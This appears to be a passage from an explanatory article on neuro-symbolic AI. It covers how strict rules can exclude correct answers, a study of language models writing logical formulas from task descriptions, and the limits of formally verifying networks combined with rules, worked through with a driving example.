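Strict rules can cause mistakes even when the network recognizes everything correctly. Suppose a stop sign has lost a corner, so the correct answer is "stop sign" but not "octagon". The network gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.99 and "octagon" a probability of 0.02. If the two labels are independent, the correct answer has a probability of 0.97.

Under the strict rule stop sign → octagon, the correct answer has a probability of 0. Conditioning divides all the probability among the other three answers:

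| answer | without the rule | with the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| stop sign, not octagon | 0.970 | 0 |
| stop sign and octagon | 0.020 | 0.66 |
| neither | 0.010 | 0.33 |
| octagon only | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

The system now gives "stop sign" a probability of only 0.66. If the network lowered its probability for "octagon" from 0.02 to 0.005, the probability of "stop sign" would fall to 0.33. Better recognition of the damaged shape would therefore make the final answer worse. A weighted rule would limit this effect.

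A rule that is too strict excludes some correct answers, and training cannot restore them while the rule is enforced. If the rule is too permissive, it allows some wrong answers, but the network can still learn from its training data that they are improbable.

### Rules written by language models

Writing rules by hand takes expertise, so Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues tested in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) whether language models could do it. They gave each model a plain-language description of a task and a list of the labels, and asked it for a logical formula. The 18 tasks included sudoku and the driving videos with 243 handwritten rules.

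The researchers compared the assignments each formula allowed with those the correct formula allowed. Precision is the share of allowed assignments that are truly legal, and recall is the share of truly legal assignments that the formula allows. Low recall is the more serious problem under hard enforcement because it makes some correct answers impossible.

The best model, gpt-oss-120b, had an average precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.84 and an F1 of 0.79. About 8% of its formulas had syntax errors. The worst model had an F1 of 0.04. Bortolotti and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights, so the strongest closed models might do better.

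The prompt also affected the results. Averaged over all the models, more detailed descriptions raised F1 from 0.33 to 0.46. Asking for Python code that used a constraint library gave an F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.36 when asking for the formula directly in the standard format for logic solvers.

Bortolotti and colleagues then took the formulas that three of the models had produced with the most successful prompting method and put them into semantic probabilistic layers. gpt-oss-120b had produced a usable formula for each of the 18 tasks, and 16 of these were exactly equivalent to the correct formula. One of the two smaller models failed to produce a usable formula for six tasks, and the other failed for seven.

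One of the two incorrect formulas from gpt-oss-120b was for the driving videos. It allowed some illegal assignments and excluded some legal ones, although the total number it allowed was only 3% too high. F1 was 0.09 lower with this formula than with the handwritten rules. But F1 also fell by 0.07 to 0.09 on several tasks where the generated formula was exactly right, so the formula's errors may not have caused the drop.

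The other incorrect formula, for the Warcraft maps, was too permissive. It allowed 1.75 times as many assignments as the correct formula, but F1 fell by only 0.03. A formula from one of the smaller models, for a puzzle about geometric shapes, was too strict. It allowed only 2% of the legal assignments, and F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.70. Correct formulas from the other models also lowered F1, but by about half as much.

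These tests measured how well the models translated descriptions into logic, and the descriptions were correct. If someone tells a language model that all taxis are yellow, a perfect translation will still be a false rule. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that experts inspect and correct the formulas, which is easier than checking a network's internal values.

### What formal verification can establish

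Formal verification can prove that a system behaves in a certain way for every input in a given range. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) applies it to neural networks combined with rules. The method bounds how much a small change to an image can raise or lower the probability of an output.

In their main example, one network detects red lights and cars in front, and another decides whether to brake or accelerate. The car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and it must always do exactly one of the two actions. The probability that the outputs satisfy these rules is

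p = p(brake) + p(accelerate) × (1 − p(red light)) × (1 − p(car))

Suppose a verifier has shown that, for every small change to a picture, p(brake) stays between 0.6 and 0.8, p(red light) between 0.5 and 0.7, and p(car) between 0.7 and 0.9. The lowest possible value of p comes from the lowest probability of braking and the highest probabilities of a red light and a car:

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.612

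This is above 0.5, so the verifier has proved that the system assigns the rules a better than even chance of being satisfied for every change in the range.

The lowest and highest values always occur when each probability is at one end of its range. With n probabilities, there may be 2ⁿ combinations to check, or over a trillion for n = 40. Manginas and colleagues avoid this by treating the networks and the compiled rules as one long calculation and tracking the range of values at each step. This is much faster, but the resulting limits can be too wide. In the example, it would ignore the fact that p(accelerate) is high only when p(brake) is low, and combine the lowest value of both:

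0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.606

The true minimum can't be lower than this estimate, so a proof based on it is valid. But the method may fail to prove that a safe system is safe. Manginas and colleagues used it to verify a safety rule for two six-layer networks on real driving images, and found that it scaled exponentially better than exact methods.

A proof that a car brakes whenever its network outputs "red light" covers only the label, which may not match what is on the road. If the network has learned to report pedestrians as red lights, the proof doesn't show that the car brakes for actual red lights. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives this as one reason why shortcuts matter.

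A proof can also cover a legal mistake. Suppose the light is red, but the first network gives "red light" a probability of 0.02 and "car" 0.01, while the second gives "accelerate" 0.95. The probability that the outputs satisfy the rules is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.97

A verifier might prove that this value stays above 0.5 for every small change to the picture, even though the car is about to drive through a red light.
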